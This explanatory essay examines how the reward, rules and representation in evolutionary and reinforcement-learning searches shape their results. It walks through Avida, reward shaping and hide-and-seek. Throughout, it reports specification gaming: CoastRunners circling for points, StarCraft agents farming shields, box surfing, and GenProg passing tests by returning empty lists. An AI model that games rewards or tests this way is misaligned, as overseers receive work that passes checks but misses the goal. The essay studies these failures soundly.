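# Discovery and Specification in Surprising Results of Evolved and Learned Systems

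## What people write into a search and what they leave it to find

Evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning are two families of search methods, which solve problems by automated trial and error. People program a way to generate candidate solutions and a way to score them, but not the solution itself. The computer tries many candidates, keeps or reinforces the ones that score well, and builds on them. Engineers use these methods to control robots, design lenses, repair software and play board games, and biologists use some of them to study evolution.

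The people who build a search choose the score, the rules of the simulated world and the form a solution can take, yet the results often surprise them. One could conclude that the computer has discovered something, or that the answer was already contained in those choices. Deciding between these views requires knowing what people actually supply.

### Evolutionary algorithms

An evolutionary algorithm is modeled on natural selection. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' first-hand accounts, describes evolution as a process that can run in any medium where replication, variation and selection occur together. In a computer, replication means copying a stored description, variation means changing the copy at random, and selection means applying a rule about which descriptions get copied. Each copy inherits most of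 what made its parent succeed.

Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer (2021), in *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms*, describe the genetic algorithm, a common form of evolutionary search, as a short cycle. The program creates a population of candidates, usually at random. It measures how well each one performs, picks parents, mixes their descriptions to make offspring and alters some of the offspring at random. The new generation goes through the same steps, until a candidate reaches some target or the program has run for a set number of rounds. The program stores and alters a string of symbols, the genotype, which produces a body or behaviour, the phenotype. Selection acts on the phenotype while mutation acts on the genotype, so the search depends a good deal on how genotypes are translated into phenotypes.

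In most engineering uses of evolutionary search, a person writes a fitness function, a formula that gives each candidate a numerical score. For a legged robot, Lehman and colleagues suggest using the distance it walks before it falls. They compare writing this function to horse breeding, where the breeder decides which trait counts.

Some digital worlds have no such formula. Small self-copying programs share one computer and compete for processor time to run and memory to hold their copies. Programs that copy themselves quickly and reliably leave many descendants, and the others die out. Biologists use these worlds to study evolution in an easier setting than nature, without aiming for a particular outcome. People still choose the instructions that a program can contain, the rate of copying errors and the supply of resources. In one experiment that Lehman and colleagues recount, the researcher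 Charles Ofria worked with programs that ran faster, and therefore multiplied faster, if they performed certain tasks, which made the speed reward close to a fitness function.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually improves one learner, called the agent, rather than a population. The agent acts in an environment with its own rules, objects and limits. At each step it receives a description of the current state and chooses an action, and the environment returns the next state and a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Learning means changing the policy so that the total reward over a trial, R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T, is as large as possible on average.

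Nobody tells the agent which action was right. One simple learning rule compares each reward with the average of earlier rewards, then makes the agent more likely to repeat an action that earned more than the average and less likely to repeat one that earned less. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. In chess, the only reward may come at the end of the game, and much of the field's mathematics deals with dividing the credit for a win among the moves that led to it.

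An evolutionary algorithm would handle the same game more crudely, playing many games with a fixed policy and counting the wins without tracking which moves mattered. This difference greatly affects efficiency but has little bearing on who supplied the answer. Vié and colleagues note that fitness in evolutionary work and reward in reinforcement learning are closely related. The word "reward" can refer to both, meaning the number that people build a search to increase.

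### The parts of a specification

A search's specification is everything people fix for it: the reward, the environment's rules, the representation, the starting point and the stopping rule. Walker2d, a standard test environment in the Gymnasium software library, has all of these in a simple form. It simulates a two-legged figure in a two-dimensional world, and the Farama Foundation, which maintains the library, describes the goal simply as walking.

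That goal has to become a number. With the default weights that the Farama Foundation lists, the reward at each time step is

reward = 1 (while the figure is "healthy") + forward speed − 0.001 × (sum of the squared joint commands).

There are six joint commands, each between −1 and 1, so the penalty for effort is at most 0.006 per step. Standing still gets a reward of 1 per step, as much as the speed term adds for moving at one metre per second. Somebody chose these weights, since the word "walking" doesn't determine them.

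The environment's rules include gravity, the ground and how the joints bend. They also define "healthy" as keeping the torso between 0.8 and 2 metres above the ground and tilted no more than one radian either way. The trial ends if the torso goes outside those limits, so even a fast crawl would fail.

The representation is the form people allow candidate solutions to take. It determines which solutions a search can express and which are one small change away from a given candidate. In the version documented in Gym Library's *Walker2D*, a policy takes in 17 numbers about the figure's position and motion and puts out the six commands. The engineer still has to choose how the policy turns those numbers into commands, for example with a neural network of a certain size. A policy that could only repeat a fixed rhythm might walk steadily, but it could never react to a stumble. The body is part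 of the specification too. The Farama Foundation's *Humanoid*, which has arms as well as legs, takes 17 commands and supplies 348 numbers, so a search there has far more to coordinate.

Each trial begins from the same posture with a small random disturbance. The search begins from an initial set of policies, which may be random or may include a policy that somebody supplies and that already partly works. The stopping rule determines how long the search continues, and so whether the designers see an early shuffling gait or a later running gait.

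Published instructions for users list much the same things. *Genetic programming* is the branch of evolutionary computation that evolves computer programs. *A Genetic Programming Tutorial* lists five things the user must settle before a run. Two concern only representation: the variables and constants a program may contain, and the operations it may use. The other three are the measure of fitness, the parameters that control the run, and the rule for ending the run and choosing the result.

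### The weasel program

A specification can contain the whole answer. The best-known example is a program that the biologist Richard Dawkins published in 1986 to explain why natural selection differs from chance. He contrasted single-step selection, in which every attempt starts from scratch, with cumulative selection, in which each attempt starts from the best result of the previous attempt.

The target is a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. It has 28 characters, and each can be any of 27 symbols, the 26 capital letters and the space. There are 27²⁸ possible strings, about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰, so a program typing at random would have one chance in that number of producing the line on each attempt.

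Dawkins's program starts with a random string and makes many copies of it, with occasional errors. It compares each copy with the stored line and breeds the next generation from the closest match. The natural way to score resemblance is to count how many of the 28 places hold the correct character. In his first run, the starting string had three correct characters. The first winning copy differed from its parent in one place, where an S had replaced a K.

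| Generation | Winning string | Correct characters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `WDLTMNLT DTJBSWIRZREZLMQCO P` | 4 |
| 20 | `MELDINLS IT ISWPRKE Z WECSEL` | 20 |
| 30 | `METHINGS IT ISWLIKE B WECSEL` | 24 |
| 43 | `METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL` | 28 |

Two further runs took 64 and 41 generations. In most versions of the program, according to RationalWiki's *Dawkins weasel*, any letter can mutate at any time, so correct letters are not locked in place. Selection preserves them because copies that lose them usually score lower.

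A simplified version of the program shows why it is fast. Suppose each copy changes exactly one character, picked at random, to one of the 26 other symbols, and the program keeps the copy unless its score has fallen. If *w* characters are still wrong, a copy improves with probability (*w*/28) × (1/26), or *w*/728. The last character therefore takes 728 copies on average, and going from 3 correct characters to all 28 takes about 2,800. Random guessing would take about 10⁴⁰ tries, so this is a fair demonstration of what cumulative selection can do.

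The search depends entirely on partial credit, though. If the score were 1 for the complete line and 0 for everything else, the program could not rank one wrong string above another, and the search would be no better than typing at random. The program can give partial credit because it stores the finished line and checks each letter against it. (Active information, a measure in bits of a search's advantage over blind sampling, quantifies this kind of help.) If the stored line were replaced with another of the same length, the program would find that one about as quickly. It finds only the line its author typed in, which anyone could read in the code. Dawkins himself warned that the program is misleading in this respect, since natural evolution has no distant target.

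### Scores that leave the answer open

The reward for Walker2d includes a term for forward speed but none for knee angle, so an engineer can use it to score any gait without having one in mind. A reward like this measures what a solution does without specifying what it looks like. This leaves room for discovery, meaning a result of the search that its designers neither wrote into the specification nor could have stated before running the search.

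A result was written into a search if a person could read it off the specification without running the search. By this test, the weasel line is not a discovery, but a set of well-timed joint movements is. This test is more useful than asking whether the specification implies the result. In a sense it always does, because a computer that runs the same code with the same random numbers ends in the same place every time. If implying a result were the same as writing it in, nobody could ever learn anything from a calculation.

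Whether the designers "could have stated" a result is harder to settle. GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving it, scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. Lehman and colleagues describe what happened when researchers gave it a program that sometimes failed to sort a list of numbers, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has no elements out of order. Nobody had written down that solution, but a careful tester might have thought of it given some time, so cases like this are close to the boundary between results the designers could have stated and results they could not.

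Most results combine what people specified with what the search found. The designers of Walker2d specified two legs, an upright posture and a direction of travel, and left the timing to the search. Karl Sims left more open in 1994, when he evolved both the bodies of simulated creatures, made of connected blocks, and the neural networks that moved them. He rewarded average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping for limbs or snake-like motion. According to Lehman and colleagues, the search instead found tall, rigid creatures that briefly reached a high speed by falling over, some of them adding a somersault.

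### Four questions about a result

Arguments about surprising results tend to treat four separate questions as one: whether the designers built the result in, whether they expected it, whether it holds outside the simulator (the software that computes what happens in an artificial environment), and whether it is new to the world.

Four questions about a result call for different evidence. Inspecting the specification shows whether the designers put the result in. Whether they expected it depends on the designers themselves. Lehman and colleagues define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, and they locate it in the experimenter's subjective experience. To learn whether a result holds elsewhere, somebody has to try it in another simulator, on other hardware or in the physical world, and success there is called transfer. Whether a result is new depends on what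 other people already knew, and newness comes in degrees.

Whether a result was specified, whether it is new and whether it would work in the physical world are separate questions. Sims neither specified nor expected the falling creatures. Tall, rigid things also topple in the physical world, so the trick probably transfers, but it would be odd to call falling over new. Lehman and colleagues describe a lens system, found by evolutionary search, that outperformed by a factor of two the designs an earlier paper had identified as probably optimal. It met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Nobody had asked for that, and quite possibly nobody had proposed it before. The optical calculation may be sound, but no workshop will make a lens that thick.

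People can also expect a system to succeed without expecting the particular solution it finds. DeepMind built AlphaGo to win at the board game Go, so its wins were no accident. In the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, it played its 37th move on the fifth line of the board, although players learn to make that type of move only on the third or fourth. In an interview reproduced by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver, who was there with the DeepMind team, recalls that Go players thought the operator might have made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and Silver says it is now part of what Go players know.

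A single run can produce both rediscoveries and discoveries. AlphaGo Zero, a later system, learned by playing against itself for 40 days. According to Silver, it arrived at the joseki that human players use, which are standard patterns of play in the corners of the board. This was rediscovery, because nobody had given the system these patterns but anyone at DeepMind could have looked them up in a book. Later in the run, the program dropped some of the human joseki in favour of others that, Silver says, humans did not know and top players now study. These count as discoveries, and apparently new ones. Players could easily use them on a physical board because the rules of Go are the same there as on the computer, an advantage that a simulated robot does not have. The claim that these joseki were new is the weakest part of the account, because it covers everything Go players had ever tried and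 rests on the recollection of one of the system's makers. It has some support from the fact that professionals took up the patterns.

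## How the reward shapes the result

The weasel program finds its target line because its reward contains that line. Most rewards contain far less of the answer and influence results in other ways. Designers often reward steps towards a goal that the search would otherwise never reach. They also reward something easy to measure in place of what they want, and sometimes learn only afterwards that a system can score well on the measure without doing what they wanted.

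A reward can contain the answer less obviously than a stored line of Shakespeare does. Suppose an engineer scored the Walker2d figure by how closely its joint angles matched a recording of a person walking. The search would still have to find joint commands that produce those angles, which may be difficult, but the gait would come from the recording. The standard reward for forward speed does not specify a gait. An experiment on evolving computer programs shows that even a reward for one exact result can leave the method unspecified.

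### Rewarding the steps to a hard function

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues asked whether random mutation and selection could build a complex function out of simpler ones. They used Avida, software that runs competing self-copying programs called digital organisms. Each organism's genome is a loop of instructions drawn from a set of 26, and a simulated processor executes them in order.

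Every population began with 3,600 copies of one ancestor, a program of 50 instructions that the researchers wrote by hand. Fifteen instructions made it copy itself, and the other 35 were repeats of an instruction that does nothing, which left plenty of space for mutations to fill. Copying errors changed, added or deleted instructions, initially at an average of 0.225 mutations per copy. The world had room for only 3,600 organisms, so every newborn replaced an existing one. Each run lasted about as long as the ancestor would take to go through 15,900 generations.

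An organism needed energy to execute its instructions, and one that got energy faster copied itself sooner. Each organism received a basic supply in proportion to the length of its genome. It could multiply that supply by reading strings of 32 ones and zeros and producing the correct answer to a logic function. The researchers rewarded nine functions, the hardest of which was EQU, short for "equals". EQU requires a 1 wherever two strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ. For the short strings 1100 and 1010, the answer is 1001.

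Only one of the 26 instructions performs logic. It is called NAND, and it gives a 0 where both inputs are 1 and a 1 everywhere else. An organism has to build every other function out of NAND operations, and the reward for a function doubled with each one that it needed:

| Functions | NAND operations needed | Energy supply multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR_N | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND_N | 3 | 8 |
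| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

The multipliers compounded, so an organism that performed NOT and AND got 2 × 4 = 8 times the basic supply. An organism could earn each reward only once in its life. One wrong digit among the 32 meant no reward, so an almost correct EQU earned nothing, whereas the weasel program gives credit for every correct letter. Any reward on the way to EQU therefore had to come from the other eight functions.

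Lenski and colleagues tested how much those eight contributed by rerunning the experiment without some or all of the rewards for them. Rerunning an experiment with a supplied ingredient removed is called an ablation.

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler eight | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

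None of the 50 populations rewarded only for EQU evolved it, even though they produced more different genomes on average than the populations rewarded for all nine functions (21.5 million against 12.2 million). They produced more because their genomes tended to be smaller and their generations shorter. EQU is certainly much rarer without rewards for the other functions, but it may not be impossible, since zero successes in 50 is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

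The 360 populations covered all 36 ways of leaving out the rewards for one or two simpler functions, with ten populations for each. At least one population evolved EQU in every case, so no single function or pair of functions was indispensable. The overall success rate was lower than with all nine rewards, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.076). Ten populations per case are too few to tell which simpler functions help most.

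In one population, the researchers traced the origin of EQU to the 111th step of the line of descent, counting only generations in which a child's genome differed from its parent's. A change to a single instruction produced it, but the genome had 60 instructions by then, and EQU stopped working if the researchers disabled any one of 35 of them. Of those 35, 22 also served simpler functions, and most were already in place because those functions had been rewarded.

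The mutation just before the one that produced EQU destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. When Lenski and colleagues reversed the earlier mutation in the first organism to perform EQU, EQU disappeared. A person planning a path to EQU would be unlikely to include that mutation.

In other populations, EQU first appeared after anywhere from 51 to 721 steps, and the number of instructions it depended on ranged from 17 to 43. The figure of 17 is an undercount, because that genome had some redundant parts that disabling instructions one at a time failed to reveal. Evolution did not improve on the researchers' own shortest program for EQU, which has 19 instructions.

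The designers of the Avida experiment supplied an ancestor that could already copy itself, an instruction set that included NAND, the mutation rates, and rewards that rose with difficulty. They chose EQU as the hardest function and knew that it could be built from NAND. The evolved programs, the order in which functions appeared, and the choice of which simpler functions to build on all arose during the runs. The evolved ways of performing EQU are therefore a better candidate for discovery than EQU itself, since nobody wrote them down and their details would have been very hard to predict. EQU itself was not a discovery, because it was already listed in the reward table.

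Lenski and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they "stacked the deck" by rewarding simpler functions. They reply that evolutionary theory requires exactly this, and that EQU never evolved without those rewards. This is a good biological reply, because they were testing the hypothesis that complex features arise by modifying simpler features that were themselves useful. It doesn't establish how often such a series of steps exists in nature. In making this reply, they also concede that the result depended on rewards people had chosen, and later critics tried to measure that dependence in bits.

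### Shaping rewards that leave the best policy alone

Reinforcement learning runs into the same difficulty when the reward for success comes too rarely to learn from. The usual remedy is a shaping reward, an extra reward for intermediate steps. But an agent can then earn more by repeating those steps than by reaching the goal.

A lecture by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a simple example. A cyclist moves back and forth along a short row of positions that ends at a goal. The reward is −1 for each move and 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back still gives −1, so each round trip adds 1. Given enough time, the cyclist collects more reward by going back and forth than by finishing. Something similar happened in 1998, when Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm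 trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal without penalising it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a way to avoid this, which is the subject of Klassen's lecture. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s. States that seem closer to success get a higher potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

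F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much less a reward counts if it comes one step later. With γ = 1, the extra reward is the change in potential. If the cyclist's positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a move forward adds 3 to the reward and a move back subtracts 3. Going forward and back again then gives a total reward of −2, the same as without the shaping reward.

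The theorem says that adding F never changes which policies are best, whatever potential the designer picks. To see why, add up the extra rewards for an agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, discounting each one for the time it takes to arrive:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials in the middle all cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the trial ends in a state whose potential is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The same is true in the limit of an endless trial if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because γᵀ shrinks towards zero. The agent doesn't control which state it starts in, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and their order stays the same. Klassen points out that a nearly optimal policy therefore also remains nearly optimal.

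Shaping adds the same total to every policy's reward, but it still helps because the agent learns from individual steps, and the potential gives it information earlier. A designer who had already solved the problem could set Φ(s) to the highest total reward that an agent can get from state s onwards. The best action would then have an average shaped reward of zero and every worse action a negative one, so the agent would only need to look one step ahead.

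In practice the potential is a rough guess. In one of the 1999 experiments, an agent crossed a grid on which each move had an 80% chance of going in the intended direction. The potential was minus the estimated number of moves still needed, which was the number of squares to the goal divided by 0.8.

Many agents learn by estimating how much reward each action will eventually bring. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that adding potential-based shaping to such an agent produces the same updates throughout learning as adding the potential to its initial estimates. A good potential therefore gives the agent a better starting point. A misleading one can slow learning down, but it cannot make a bad policy optimal.

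That guarantee covers the best policy, but a run may stop before the agent reaches it. In a short run, a potential can steer the agent towards one kind of solution over another. Shaping also doesn't help an evolutionary algorithm that scores candidates only by their total reward. If all candidates start in the same state, shaping adds the same constant to every score and doesn't affect which candidates are selected.

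The rewards for simpler functions in Avida, by contrast, changed which organisms were fittest. An organism that performed all eight simpler functions but not EQU had its energy supply multiplied by 2²⁰, or about a million, while one that performed only EQU had it multiplied by 32. An organism could not profit by endlessly repeating a function, because each function earned a reward only once in a lifetime.

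### Shields that grow back

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) left out such a rule. It turns the video game StarCraft II into 22 small battles that test whether reinforcement learning agents can cooperate. A separate agent controls each unit on one side and perceives only what is near that unit, while the game's own scripted program controls the enemy. The aim is to win as many battles as possible, and experimenters can choose to reward only the outcome, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. By default, though, the reward also depends on the damage each side deals and the units it kills.

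Some enemy units have shields, which attackers must wear down before they can harm the unit's health. A shield grows back if the attacks stop. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that agents learned to exploit this. They passed up chances to kill shielded enemies, let the shields recover and then damaged them again. He gave no figures for how often this happened, but a small calculation shows why it is unsurprising.

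In an example with invented numbers, the agents face a single enemy with 50 points of shield and 100 points of health. They earn a reward of 1 for each point of damage and 50 for winning. The shield can grow back ten times within the time limit, and running out of time counts as a loss.

| | Kill the enemy at once | Strip the shield 11 times and never kill |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for damage | 150 | 550 |
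| Reward for winning | 50 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 550 |

A bigger bonus for winning would not remove the incentive to strip the shield repeatedly, because agents could still kill the enemy just before time ran out and collect both rewards.

A potential-based reward removes the gain from letting the enemy's shield grow back and stripping it again. If γ is 1 and the potential is minus the enemy's remaining shield and health, the potential starts at −150. Stripping the shield raises it to −100, which earns the agents 50. When the shield grows back, the potential returns to −150 and they lose 50, so each full cycle adds zero. Each hit still brings an immediate reward.

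The theorem requires the potential to be zero at the end of the battle. If the agents kill the enemy, the potential reaches zero without any adjustment. If time runs out, the designer must count the final step as a move to a potential of zero. The shaping reward then adds up to 150 in both cases, so the total is 200 after a win and 150 after a loss, and the difference of 50 is the value of winning. Without this adjustment, the shaping reward would depend on how much damage the enemy had at the end, which could affect the agents' choice between a cautious plan and a risky one.

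It would be simpler to stop rewarding damage to shields, but someone would first have to notice that shields are the problem. Samvelyan and colleagues allow experimenters to adjust the default reward but strongly discourage tuning it separately for each battle. This rule makes sense for comparing learning methods, since a reward tailored to one battle can include much of the experimenter's own strategy. Fixing the reward did not end the surprises, and agents later broke the simulator itself.

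### Measures that stand in for the goal

Designers often have little choice but to reward a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for their actual goal. In the computer game NetHack, the player must go to the bottom of a dungeon, retrieve an amulet and return to the surface. According to Dharna and colleagues, success is so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning has nothing to learn from, much like the Avida populations rewarded only for EQU. Researchers therefore tend to use the game's score, which also goes up when the player kills monsters, collects gold or descends a level. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed near the top of the dungeon and killed monsters.

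The best-known case is a boat race in the video game CoastRunners, where players earn points by hitting targets along the course but earn nothing directly for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the company's researchers trained an agent to maximise the score, assuming that a high score would go along with finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race.

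This is a reward exploit, meaning behaviour that earns reward within the environment's intended rules but misses the designers' goal. Besides the scoring rule, the exploit required targets that reappeared, with three of them close enough together for a boat to circle between them. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have learned to go in circles if the targets had been elsewhere or if there had been no lagoon. If targets never came back, the same scoring rule would give the boat a reason to continue along the course to the remaining targets.

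DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. The description fits because the boat gains points when it hits a target and loses none when the target comes back, as with the StarCraft shields. However, the researchers at OpenAI took these points from the game's existing score rather than designing them as a training aid. The game's makers had written that score for people, who understand without being told that the point of a race is to finish it.

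The success of Karl Sims's falling creatures also depended on their environment, including the ten-second limit on each trial. A tall creature that moves 10 metres by toppling over and then lies still averages a respectable 1 metre per second over ten seconds. Over 1,000 seconds it would average 0.01 metres per second, and almost any creature that could crawl would do better. Falling also required gravity, an upright starting position and the freedom to grow tall, since a creature that starts high up can turn its potential energy into speed without using any muscles. The falling creatures obeyed the simulated physics, unlike some of Sims's swimmers, which exploited an error in it.

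The solution was to change the trial but keep speed as the measure. Lehman and colleagues explain that creatures had to be given time at the start of each simulation to use up the energy in their initial stance before motion was rewarded. A creature that could only fall over had therefore finished falling before scoring began.

Replacing the measure can work less well. Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work, wanted creatures that jumped as high as possible. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but some produced tall towers that scored well by standing still. Krcah then rewarded the height of the block that had started out lowest, which a motionless tower cannot increase.

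Some of the new creatures scored almost ten times better, which by itself would have suggested an enormous improvement in jumping. But when Krcah watched them, he saw long poles with a few large blocks at the top. Each creature kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot high into the air as it turned over. The new measure excluded towers, but it still rewarded height, and the creatures could grow as tall as before.

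### Searching without a goal

A reward can also fail without being exploited. In the StarCraft battle "corridor", six units face 24 enemies. A good way for the six to win is to move first to a narrow passage, where the enemies cannot surround them. Samvelyan and colleagues trained agents on this battle with three learning methods, 12 times each. With all three methods, the agents tended to attack straight away for the damage reward, and the median win rate was zero. Winning would have earned more, and in one run the agents did win 75% of their battles. But moving to the passage earns nothing until the fighting starts there, so the reward did not encourage the agents to try it.

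Researchers in evolutionary computation call a reward deceptive when following it leads away from the goal. The standard example is a robot in a maze that scores higher the closer it gets to the exit. If a dead end is one metre from the exit, on the wrong side of a wall, and the correct route first leads six metres away, a robot in the dead end outscores any robot that has covered only the first part of the correct route. Selection therefore keeps the robots in the dead end, and their offspring have to score lower before they can reach the exit.

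Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that rewarding progress towards a goal can prevent a search from reaching it. Their alternative, novelty search, scores each candidate only by how much its behaviour differs from behaviour the search has already produced. A common measure of this difference is the average distance to the most similar earlier behaviours.

In a maze, behaviour might mean the place where a robot ends up. The first robot to reach a dead end then gets a high score for novelty, but later robots get little for going to the same place. This pushes the search elsewhere, including along routes that lead away from the exit. Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search significantly outperformed goal-based search at navigating a maze and at making a two-legged figure walk. They conclude that ignoring the objective is the best way to solve some problems.

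A maze suits the method well because its walls limit where a robot can end up, so a search that keeps reaching new places has a good chance of finding the exit. The goal is still part of the specification, but it has moved from the reward to the stopping rule, because somebody has to program the search to stop when a robot reaches the exit.

The designer also has to decide what makes two behaviours different. Comparing final positions directs the search towards new parts of the maze. If the designer compared the robots' entire paths instead, countless ways of wandering around the first corridor would count as new, and the search could spend a very long time there. Comparing wheel speeds would reward new ways of driving, whether or not they took the robot anywhere new. Choosing final positions builds in the knowledge that location is what matters in a maze, though it doesn't reveal the route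 to the exit.

Dharna and colleagues describe a case in which this choice went wrong. A programmer named Whidden wanted a reinforcement learning agent to explore Pokémon Red, a long adventure game. His program stored reduced copies of the screens the agent had seen and gave a reward whenever the current screen differed enough from all of them. The agent soon left the starting room and went outdoors, but then stopped at a spot in the first town with moving water, animated flowers and people walking about. The screen kept changing there, so the agent could collect novelty rewards by standing still. Whidden raised the amount by which a screen had to differ to count as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

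## How the rules of the environment shape the result

The boat in CoastRunners could circle for points only because its course had a lagoon and targets that reappeared. The environment's rules and objects, together with a candidate's body and senses, determine which behaviours are possible, and the reward ranks those the candidate tries. Designers can therefore steer a search towards behaviour that the reward does not specify, sometimes through a rule they added for convenience.

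### A rule about falling over

A trial in Walker2d ends when the figure's torso drops too low. This rule avoids wasting computing time on a figure that is lying on the ground, and it is also a large part of how the environment defines "walking".

In *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, Batra and colleagues (2023) trained simulated humanoids with a method that looks for many different good policies instead of a single best one. Batra told Dharna and colleagues that when no rule ended the trial if the humanoid dropped below a minimum height, it got around by gliding on its hips.

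This is one researcher's recollection, but a calculation with invented numbers shows why it is plausible. Suppose the reward at each step equals forward speed and a trial lasts 1,000 steps. A humanoid that walks upright at 1 metre per second collects 1,000. One that drops to its hips and slides at 2 metres per second collects about 2,000. If the trial instead ends when the humanoid drops, and it drops after 20 steps, it collects at most 40. The rule about falling therefore changes which policy scores higher, even though the reward formula stays the same.

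Designers can also write such a rule in more than one way. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess and colleagues (2017) tried two versions for a humanoid. One ended the trial when the head came within 0.9 metres of the feet, the other when it came within 1.1 metres of the ground. They found that results tended to be sensitive to this choice, but also to the learning algorithm, the reward and the initial policy. Separate runs with identical settings still produced quite different gaits. Heess and colleagues thought the humanoid's many joints made it prone to exploit gaps in the task's specification.

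### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated game of hide-and-seek built at OpenAI. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers among randomly placed walls and rooms. At each time step, the hiders get a reward of 1 if no seeker can see any of them and −1 otherwise. The seekers get the opposite reward. Neither side is rewarded for touching objects.

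Each game includes two ramps and three to nine boxes, at least three of them long. An agent can move, grab an object in front of it and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers cannot move and all rewards are zero, which gives the hiders time to prepare. An agent that goes too far outside an 18-metre square gets a penalty of −10.

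The agents learned by playing against each other, so each team faced opponents that improved along with it. Their strategies changed in six stages:

| Strategy | Team | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| Chasing and running away | Both | From early on |
| Building forts out of boxes and locking them | Hiders | About 25 million |
| Using a ramp to get into a fort | Seekers | About 100 million |
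| Dragging the ramps to the edge of the area and locking them there | Hiders | About 110 million |
| Riding on a box to get into a fort | Seekers | About 380 million |
| Locking every box and ramp before building a fort | Hiders | Later still |

Baker and colleagues found that their standard set-up took about 132.3 million games and 34 hours to reach the ramp defence.

The penalty for leaving the play area rules out an easier way to hide. In a world without an edge, a hider could hold a box between itself and the seekers and keep moving away. Baker and colleagues report that hiders did this, and list it among the ways agents exploited the design of the environment. Running away is a reward exploit because the hider stays out of sight but ends the game the designers intended. It would also have given hiders less reason to build forts and seekers less reason to climb into them.

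Baker and colleagues use the term "box surfing" for riding on a box, which is possible because of how the simulation handles movement. The action for moving applies a force directly to the agent, whether or not the agent is on the ground, and the grabbing action ties the agent to the box. A seeker could therefore drag a box next to a locked ramp, walk up the ramp onto the box, grab the box beneath it and push itself along, moving the box with it. When the box reached the fort, the seeker jumped in. A person standing on a crate can't drag it across a room by pulling on it, because their feet push the crate backwards as hard as their hands pull it forwards.

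Seekers could not move a ramp that the hiders had locked, but they could still climb it. The ramp was in the wrong place, so they used box surfing to cover the distance to the hiders. Box surfing is a simulator exploit, meaning behaviour that earns reward through an error or omission in the software that runs or scores the environment. In this case, the software did not check that the agent had something to push against.

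### Changing the game

Baker and colleagues reran the game with less variety in its layout to see which stages still appeared:

| Agents per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, varied shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9, varied shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, varied shapes | Random | None | 4 |
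| 1 | 3–9, varied shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Fixed | None | 2 |

They conclude that variety helps the later strategies appear. But every drop in the table comes after they removed the walls, which hiders can also use to build forts. A hider can turn a room into a fort by blocking its doorway, but on open ground it needs enough boxes to enclose itself completely, so the table can't separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of having walls to build against. In two of the wall-less versions with one agent per team, the hiders again ran away and carried boxes as shields.

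Small changes to the rules also changed what the agents did with the objects. In a simpler version with one room in a corner of the area, Baker and colleagues let agents lock boxes but not ramps. Hiders could no longer lock the ramp at the edge of the area, so they pulled it into the room and then blocked the doors with boxes.

Another version added food that disappeared when a hider ate it and reappeared elsewhere in a central square. To eat safely, hiders needed a fort that enclosed the whole square. They learned to build one when the square's sides were a fifth of the length of the play area, and learned about three times faster when the sides were a sixth. When the sides were a quarter, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. The reward was the same in all three cases, but a modest change in the size of the square determined whether the hiders built the large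 fort.

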